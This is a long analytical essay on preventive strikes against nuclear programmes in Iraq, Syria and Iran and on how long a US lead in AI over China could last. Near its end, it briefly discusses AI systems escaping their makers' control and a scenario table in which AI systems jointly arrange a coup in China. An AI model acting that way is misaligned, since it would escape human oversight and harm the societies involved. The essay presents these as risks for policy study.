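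### Ambiguity and the Begin Doctrine

Israeli governments neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons. They usually say that Israel will not be the first to introduce such weapons into the Middle East, but they have never explained what "introduce" means. Historians generally estimate that Israel assembled its first crude devices shortly before the Six-Day War of June 1967. Outside estimates of the present arsenal range from 90 to 400 warheads, and arms-control researchers most often use about 90. Analysts infer these numbers largely from how much plutonium the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, could have made.

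Ambiguity lets Israel deter its neighbours, who assume it has nuclear weapons, without an announcement that they would have to respond to. It also helps the United States, which opposes the spread of nuclear weapons but supports Israel. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection. When other governments propose a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, Israel answers that regional peace has to come first. Its neighbours want it to accept inspection much sooner, so the two sides disagree about the order of these steps, much as Baruch and Gromyko did in 1946.

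The second part of the policy is public. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared, "We shall not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction". *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Berenji, 2025) describes the resulting Begin Doctrine, under which Israel will stop states that seek its elimination from acquiring such weapons. While other holders of a monopoly tried to estimate how long it would last, Begin committed Israel to prolonging its own by preventive attack.

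### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, usually called Osirak. That September Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic bomb. Israel first tried sabotage, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. Its agents damaged the reactor cores at a French plant in April 1979 and may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had begun operating, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

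Osirak was an inefficient source of plutonium, but experts disagreed widely about how much it could make. The table uses the estimates Reiter collected, which don't consider whether inspectors would have noticed. The last column assumes a bomb needs 5 kilograms of plutonium, the lowest amount Reiter thinks possible.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
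| Israel | 8 kg | About 7 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, late 1979 | 2 kg | 2 years 6 months |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | Not given | 10 to 30 years |

By every estimate except the last, a reactor started in 1982 would have produced enough plutonium for an Iraqi bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter's case that the raid was unnecessary therefore depends heavily on inspection. French technicians worked at the site all the time, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, would have come as often as every two weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying it.

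Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who thought Iraq could evade these checks. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for some months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. That is a good answer for the early 1980s, but Iraq had agreed to French inspections of the site only until 1989, and an Israeli planner had reason to worry about what would happen afterwards.

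### What Iraq did after the raid

Saddam responded by enlarging the nuclear programme and hiding it. He brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the loss of Osirak while the new work went on elsewhere.

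Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years after the raid, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to learn, and later to make its plutonium in another reactor not under inspection.

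Some testimony conflicts with her account. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who left Iraq, wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. But other Iraqis and a former weapons inspector have challenged Hamza's reliability, and an order to build a bomb is not the same as an organised programme. Israel was probably right that Saddam eventually wanted a bomb, but it probably underestimated how long he would have needed to get one from this reactor.

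Defenders of the raid reply that it delayed Iraq's nuclear programme. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of it Reiter considers the best, argues that losing the reactor made Iraq switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it never mastered. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argues that the delay was just long enough, because the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme for good. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier.

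Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. It had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and Jafar expected to have 1,000 by 1993 or 1994. But the length of the delay depends on what would have happened without the raid. If Iraq could have made plutonium undetected at the rate Israel feared, the raid delayed it by about ten years. If France and the IAEA would have stopped Iraq, Israel gained nothing from the raid, which gave Saddam a reason to start sooner. Pollack's argument also depends on the invasion of Kuwait, which led to the 1991 war and which nobody in Israel could have counted on in 1981.

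### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The American government later identified it as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate.

Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* describes the Syrian programme as clandestine and thwarted. Chellaney (2025) argues in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that Israel's strike only delayed Syria's ambitions, but no public evidence shows that Syria rebuilt the reactor.

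Braut-Hegghammer's explanation of when strikes work fits Syria well. A state with only the beginnings of a programme may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may struggle to find another supplier. A state that can already produce its own nuclear fuel has the experts to rebuild, and its officials and scientists have a stake in doing so. Syria had few experts and depended on North Korea. Inspectors would have hindered plutonium production at Osirak, but Syria had hidden its reactor from the IAEA. The case for bombing was therefore stronger in 2007 than in 1981. Syria is still an imperfect test, because civil war broke out less than four years after the strike and would have made it very difficult to build a new reactor.

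### Iran in June 2025

Iran was a much harder target. Its enrichment plants were spread across several sites, some deep underground, and its own engineers could make centrifuges. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a level suited to power stations. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

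Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that a first bomb requires 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran's stock contained about 265 kilograms, enough for ten bombs with some left over, which matches the figure that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

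On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to explain undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning. Deptula's *Israel and the Real Lessons of the Strikes on Iran* reports 1,500 combat sorties and more than 900 targets in 12 days. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. Israel had no bombs heavy enough to destroy the Fordow plant, which is inside a mountain.

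President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. According to Berenji, early intelligence reports put the setback at several months to a few years. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities, while the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found the deep enrichment halls at Natanz structurally intact. The Mitzpeh's *The Iran-Israel War* (2025) reports both views.

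These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they may measure different things. Replacing a large enrichment plant could well take years. But if Iran kept its 60 per cent enriched uranium, it could finish enriching enough for a bomb in a much smaller plant, which would be easier to hide.

### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

The ceasefire of June 2025 lasted just over eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, with hundreds of air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump has insisted that the purpose was to prevent an Iranian bomb, though American officials also spoke of changing the regime. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies in the region and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route. The heaviest fighting subsided in April, but later truces failed and the war had not ended by November.

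Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the new war also damaged nuclear facilities. The extent of the damage is unclear because Iran has not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. In September 2026, inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

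Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 left the main questions open:

- **The uranium.** Inspectors could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.
- **The known enrichment plants.** The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of them except the one at Isfahan, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).
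- **The Isfahan plant.** The IAEA did not know exactly where it was, what state it was in or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network that the United States and Israel had bombed.

Grossi said in March that he believed much of the highly enriched uranium was in those tunnels. In June, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, he described a "widespread impression" that it had not moved. This is an informed guess, since nobody from the IAEA has checked. The agency had not found that Iran had diverted material to a weapon, but could not rule it out. The American government has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that its intelligence has gaps.

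### Whether strikes delay a programme

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime strikes delayed the targeted programmes modestly. Attacks during wars were less effective, often because the attacker missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies left much of Iraq's programme intact because they had never found it.

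The peacetime finding rests on only two cases, Osirak and al-Kibar, and Osirak is the case scholars dispute most. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps expected strikes on Iran to be less successful because Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work at one known site, while Iran had spread out its facilities and might have secret ones. Iraq had also lost its supplier when France refused to rebuild Osirak, but Iran no longer needed one.

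They also doubted that anyone would attack, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. That changed in 2024, when the two countries exchanged strikes. Their technical argument has held up better. The 2025 strikes damaged enrichment plants more than sceptics expected, but the uncertainty about the stockpile and the Isfahan plant is the kind of problem they described.

### What made the strikes possible, and their price

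Israel attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It could also find most of their nuclear sites, which the United States could not do in the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. Israel's nuclear weapons may have discouraged its enemies from responding with all-out war, but it used conventionally armed aircraft for each strike.

The attack on Iran took much more preparation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) describes the June 2025 campaign as the culmination of years of covert operations and sanctions. After October 2023, Israel also weakened Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, and destroyed Iranian air defences. Even then, Israel needed the United States to attack Fordow. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an opinion article published as the war began, had called such help unlikely.

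Each strike can also make the next one harder to plan. Before the June 2025 strikes, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Their reports showed how much uranium Iran had declared and where it was, though they could not reveal secret sites. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation, partly restored it in September, and ended that arrangement in November. Berenji points out that Israel may now want to attack at intervals, as it has against armed groups in Gaza and Lebanon, but will find it harder to judge when and where an attack is necessary.

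The United States has borne much of the cost of the war. By November 2026 its Defense Department put military spending on the war at $48.3 billion, and the blockade in the Strait of Hormuz had caused a worldwide fuel crisis. Israel's earlier strike on the Osirak reactor was a much smaller operation, in which eight aircraft destroyed the target in two minutes.

Fear of retaliation or international condemnation may not restrain governments much. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered it, and found that neither prospect deterred them. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other state might use its bomb or become more aggressive.

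### The dispute over law and strategy

Israel called the Osirak raid self-defence, and its supporters called it pre-emptive. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it. The raid was preventive by the usual definition, since the reactor was not running and Iraq was not about to attack with a bomb. Defenders answer that requiring an attack to be imminent makes little sense for nuclear weapons, because a small country that waits until then may act too late. Critics reply that almost any state could use this argument against a rival it distrusts.

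Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the strikes which delayed a programme came well before the threat was imminent, when the law is least likely to permit them.

In the legal dispute over Iran, both sides have more facts to cite. Defenders of the strikes can cite Iran's breach of its inspection obligations, its large stock of 60 per cent uranium, which has no convincing civilian use, and its missile attacks on Israel in 2024. But the IAEA board's finding of a breach did not authorise force, and Grossi holds that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and international law. He states this in a report whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. The IAEA answers that a state may not suspend its inspection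 agreement under any circumstances.

Supporters of the strikes say that Iran had come close to a bomb while negotiations dragged on, and that only force set it back. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, predicts that Iran, "like Iraq and Syria before it", will probably be unable to restart its programme. The comparison with Syria is reasonable, but Iraq did restart its programme after 1981, and stopping it took a much larger war. Writing four months before the second war, Horschig (2025) argues more narrowly in *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy* that the June attacks did not set back international efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

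Critics such as Chellaney think that defending the monopoly by force encourages the proliferation it is meant to prevent. Bombing cannot remove what Iranian scientists know, and Berenji thinks Iran's leaders may conclude that staying just short of a bomb was a mistake. That position had left Iran with a programme worth attacking but no weapon to deter an attack. The strikes gave Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb, but also better evidence that Israel and the United States would attack if they caught Iran building one.

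## How long a lead in AI lasts and whether it could become decisive

In 2026 most estimates put China between three and eight months behind the United States in AI. The American atomic monopoly, by comparison, lasted four years. A lead of a few months would hardly matter for most weapons, but it could matter in AI if AI systems took over AI research, because the leader might then pull far ahead before its rival caught up.

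### How a few months could become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument has four steps.

1. AI speeds up AI research. This would cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research on their successors and progress becomes very rapid. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites estimates of how rapid. Improvements in AI software are currently worth a doubling of computing power about every six months, and automated research might make them three to six times faster.

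2. A small lead grows. Suppose one country automates its research first and its software then improves four times as fast. Six months later its software has doubled in effectiveness four times and its rival's only once, so the gap between them is eight times larger.

3. The leader applies this research to weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which he thinks the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000.

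4. The new weapons cancel nuclear retaliation. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The Gulf War comparison fits a lead of two or three years better than one of months. If a century of progress takes a decade, a one-year lead equals ten years of ordinary progress, and an eight-month lead equals less than seven years. For eight months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 30 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could still be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast, because the leader might shut down enemy forces by hacking them before it had built many new weapons. Because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the war is no guide to Aschenbrenner's fourth step.

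*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that Aschenbrenner treats as one. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals in most conflicts but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. It might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or from a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the rivals' ability to retaliate, for example by making their submarines detectable or by stopping every incoming missile. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to get one.

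### Why nuclear retaliation would be hard to cancel

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AI could provide a strategic monopoly. He argues that the leading state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and that neither is likely against a state that takes care to protect its nuclear forces.

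A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, three will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 5 per cent. If the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that none survives rises to 74 per cent. These figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, which is unlikely, but an attacker would have no good way of estimating how the failures were related.

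The rival could also adapt, and Fearon thinks it could do so even without advanced AI of its own. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys, and choose routes and targets at random so that no computer could predict them. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

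Fearon's argument is strongest against claims that an attacker could be confident of success. He concedes that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against currently deployed forces, but expects the threatened state to respond. The argument is weaker on timing, because that state needs time to adapt and might not notice its vulnerability soon enough. Fearon also has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or control a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. Finally, his argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons. A state without them might lose a war to a rival whose dominance is limited to non-nuclear forces.

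AI could help hide weapons as well as find them. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and software that inserts false images into satellite feeds. It concludes that any decisive lead in this contest may be short and hard to recognise. That is convincing if both sides have similar AI, but if only the attacker has the best systems, the defender has to rely on the simpler measures that Fearon describes.

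### Deployment and imitation

A state with a new weapon design still has to build factories, train crews and develop working procedures. Fearon points out that these steps involve thousands of decisions by people who want different things. The American shortage of bombs, aircraft and crews after 1945 supports his point. The Modern War Institute, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, adds that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through an economy.

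Aschenbrenner answers that robots would eventually build the factories. That may be right, but people would have to build the first robots, and a rival could use the delay to catch up. Cyberattacks are the most important exception, because they need computers and network access but no new factories.

The other obstacle is imitation, and Aschenbrenner gives some of the best evidence for it. He warned that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal their methods or a finished system's weights (the numbers that store what the system has learned). With a stolen automated researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion. He also noted that in ten years China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total, which would help it power large data centres. He therefore thinks a lead would be decisive if the United States could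 keep it, but that in 2024 the country was on course to give it away.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

In a study for RAND, an American research organisation, Sytsma examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns into lasting economic dominance. AGI here means AI that can replace human labour completely. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, with three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Some versions add a gap in other capital. The gap in income per person depends on all of these.

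Each gap changes over time according to a few parameters.

- λx is the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself. It is negative if the follower catches up by imitation, and positive if better AI helps the leader to pull further ahead.
- λz does the same for the gap in use, and is always negative.
- β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use.

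If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only when both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0  and  λx × λz > β × ρ

The second condition compares the forces that close the gaps with the feedback that widens them. If λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, the left side is 0.0625 and the right side is 0.005, so the follower catches up. If λx and λz are both −0.2 but β and ρ are both 0.9, the left side is only 0.04 and the right side is 0.81. The leader then pulls away even though AI does not speed up its own development.

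A hardware shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead. The leader can spend its extra income on data centres, run more AI in them, learn from the experience and earn still more. The follower has less to invest and falls further behind.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random parameters and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table shows the outcomes after 20 years. "Fast" and "slow" refer to how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

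| Head start | Follower catches up, fast / slow | Leader at least 100 times richer, fast / slow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

In the model, a longer head start made extreme dominance more common but barely changed how often the follower caught up. That depended on the feedback between the gaps. In the remaining runs, the gap would keep growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower.

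These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, and he makes clear that they are not probabilities of what will happen. He drew λx from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so in about 62 per cent of the runs λx was positive, which means he assumed that a technology gap would widen by itself. These runs made up 96 per cent of those that reached a hundredfold gap. The other ranges also favour the leader, because the product of β and ρ averages 0.25, while the product of λx and λz cannot exceed 0.108 when both are negative.

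Sytsma tested whether a follower could still respond once the leader was five times richer, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its construction of data centres. The strongest response prevented a hundredfold gap in only 11.5 per cent of the runs with self-reinforcing AI progress. It succeeded in 92.8 per cent of the runs where progress was not self-reinforcing, though that figure rests on only about 80 runs.

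The model leaves out alliances, war and AI systems that escape control. Economic dominance also does not necessarily bring military dominance, and Sytsma does not claim it would. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet as Fearon points out, North Korea's nuclear weapons make the country very dangerous to invade.

### How large the lead was in 2026

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in spring 2026, it said the model was about three to six months behind the best in the world. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found this broadly consistent with other estimates of about seven months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the gap at eight months. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released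 eight months earlier. V4 nearly matched the top American models in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

It is less clear whether the gap was growing. CAISI thought so, and CFR considered it possible because American companies were using AI to develop their next models. The American models released in April, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, were also large improvements. But in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as rapidly closing the gap. Both trends can appear within a few months, because the measured gap grows between the follower's releases and shrinks when it releases a better model.

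The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the estimated gap in months also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a new Chinese model scores between two American models, one released five months ago and the other nine. An analyst who compares it with the better American model will report a gap of five months, and one who compares it with the weaker will report nine. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's results and compare the two lines, although this can hide a sudden change.

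All these estimates compare released models, and laboratories in either country may have better systems that they have not shown to anyone. DeepSeek and the US government also have a stake in the result, which is a reason to treat the length of the lead as uncertain between three months and eight.

### From months to capability

One way to translate a lead in time into capability is to compare the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them. If this length doubles at a steady rate, the leader's systems can complete tasks 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as long as the follower's can.

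| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

At a doubling time of four months, a four-month lead means the leader's systems can handle tasks twice as long as the follower's can, and a twelve-month lead means tasks eight times as long. The last column shows why an intelligence explosion worries people even if the lead in months stays the same, since the follower would be much further behind in capability.

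None of these factors measures military power. An AI that can complete an eight-hour programming task may be no more dangerous than one that can complete only a one-hour task, or it may be just good enough to break into a network that was previously safe. The number of systems a country can run depends on its chips, and their effect in a war depends on how the enemy protects itself. In mid-1949 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, an infinite ratio, but the Harmon committee still did not expect bombing alone to win a war.

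### Where the comparison with the atomic bomb fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often acknowledge important differences between AI and nuclear technology, several of which affect how long a lead lasts and who benefits from it.

- Private companies develop the leading AI systems, whereas governments ran the first bomb programmes. A government may therefore count a national lead as its own without controlling the systems, or even knowing exactly what they can do.

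- AI is software, and a thief who copies the weights has a working system, provided he also has enough chips to run it. The stolen design of the Nagasaki bomb, by contrast, gave the Soviet Union no weapon until it had made the plutonium.

- AI has many civilian uses. This gives companies a commercial reason to spread it, and makes it hard for inspectors to tell a military project from an ordinary one.

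- No single test is likely to announce superintelligence. The Modern War Institute doubts that anything will reveal it as clearly as radioactive dust revealed the Soviet bomb. Governments might disagree for months about whether a rival had reached the threshold, or whether they had reached it themselves.

- Governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. After Hiroshima nobody needed persuading that atomic bombs could destroy cities.

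Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are reasonable grounds for studying nuclear history, but they do not suggest that an AI lead would last as long as the atomic monopoly or end the same way.

A more basic difference is that a state could lose control of an advanced AI system. An atomic bomb has no aims of its own, so keeping it safe mostly means controlling the people who can use it. The Modern War Institute points out that the holder of a superintelligent system would also have to control the system itself, which might outwit its makers or behave unpredictably when an enemy fed it false information. If the leading state lost control, its lead would give it no advantage over its rivals, and all of them might be in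 danger.

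## Proposals to use an AI lead: race on, sabotage rivals or pause for safety

In the essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks people who want the United States to race China to AGI what they would do with the lead after winning. In Branwen's scenario, the United States gets there a year ahead, or two at most. China's leaders see that AGI is possible, declare an emergency and start a crash programme, using whatever they can borrow, steal or imitate. The United States alone has AGI for about a year.

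The essay lists several things the winner could do. It could hack China's AI programmes on a huge scale, or persuade the United Nations to ban rival systems and then bomb the Chinese mainland. It could placate China by sharing the technology. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of fast economic growth before China catches up. Branwen suspects that governments would avoid the drastic options and settle for an easier stopgap. Asking the AGI for a better idea would not help if it proposed plans the government had already rejected. Branwen also asks who would be in charge by then, since the people who advocate a race may have no say in what follows it.

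Branwen thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced this question once they knew they had no real rivals in Germany or Japan. Bush, Conant and the Franck Report did raise it, but neither Roosevelt nor Truman settled on a policy in time. A plan for an AI lead therefore has to be one that a government would carry out, as well as one that would work.

The challenge assumes that the rival catches up. An intelligence explosion might widen the gap instead, but the leader would still have to decide how to treat a nuclear-armed state that could see itself falling behind. One way to test a proposal is to work out what the leader would do, how the rival would respond and how the contest would end. The AI Futures Project, an American research group, calls this "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare.

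### A settlement once victory is certain

Aschenbrenner is more definite than most advocates of racing about how to use a lead. In *Situational Awareness*, he proposes that a US-led coalition of democracies protect its laboratories from spies and approach superintelligence with a lead of perhaps two years. It could "cash in" part of that lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Once it was clear that the coalition would win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and other adversaries and not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would have to accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects them to agree because they will know they have lost.

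He does not think a treaty could work any earlier. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a country that secretly broke the treaty could win everything.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China the deal at about the time China's leaders realise they are about to lose, which is when they would have the strongest reason to attack American data centres. He writes that the incentives for first strikes will be tremendous, and he wants the deal partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage. But if the United States waits until its victory is certain, it has to get through the most dangerous period without a deal.

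China would also have little reason to trust the promise of non-interference, because a United States with overwhelming superiority could break it at any time and China could not enforce it. The leader here has the same problem as the state that is catching up in the model of preventive war, which cannot credibly promise to go on making concessions once it is stronger. China could better enforce a deal made earlier, but Aschenbrenner thinks a deal would be unstable then.

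His precedent is the United States' offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build bombs. That bargain, which became the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, applied to countries without the bomb and did not limit the Soviet arsenal. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States offered the Soviet Union the Baruch plan, which failed.

The plan also needs a longer lead than the United States had in 2026. A six-month pause would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, but only two months of an eight-month lead.

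### A lead without a finish line

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the policy paper *2028* in May 2026. The paper predicts a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI, with no final victory. It objects to calling the competition a race because the word suggests a finish line, and it describes two ways the contest might stand in 2028.

In the first scenario, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls on advanced chips. It also stops "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second scenario, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces,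 and by selling cheap systems abroad.

Anthropic wants a longer American lead to give democracies time to set rules for AI and repair weaknesses in their computer networks before China could exploit them. Companies would also feel less pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and the United States would gain leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. Anthropic thinks talks on AI safety have the best prospects when the American lead is large.

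The argument that such a lead is possible depends mainly on China's shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. But Chinese laboratories had stayed within months of the American ones despite this shortage, which Anthropic attributes to smuggled chips, rented computers in foreign data centres and distillation. If Chinese researchers owe more to their own ideas than Anthropic believes, closing these loopholes will lengthen the lead by less than it hopes. Congress has also been slow to close them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict the use of foreign data centres, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

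Anthropic would profit from its own advice because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict, though that does not make the advice wrong. The paper is weakest on how China would respond. China does not use force to stop the United States from pulling ahead in either scenario, even though Anthropic expects frontier AI to shape the military balance and a lead in AI to spread to other military technologies. Anthropic also expects the lead to produce concessions, but the United States won few from Moscow with its atomic monopoly or its lead in multiple-warhead missiles.

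Competing indefinitely is at least a cautious aim, because it would not require the United States to subdue anyone. But Branwen's question applies again if AI progress speeds up as much as Anthropic predicts, because a lead of one or two years might then threaten China's survival as a great power. The paper has no plan for that situation.

### Sabotage, a short pause or full speed

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed Plan A, a verified deal with China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call this the least bad plan they know of. They also worked through several alternatives, three of which use an American lead without a deal.

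| Plan | What the United States does | What China does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: Fight China | Puts all American AI work under the President and sabotages Chinese data centres and chip factories, first by hacking and later with military strikes | Refuses to stop, and by 2031 is on course for superintelligence within the year | The President has to choose between war and handing control to AI systems |
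| C: Burn the Lead | Pauses for a few months during the intelligence explosion to work on safety | Resists a pause and keeps going | War, or a coup in China that American and Chinese AI systems arrange between them |
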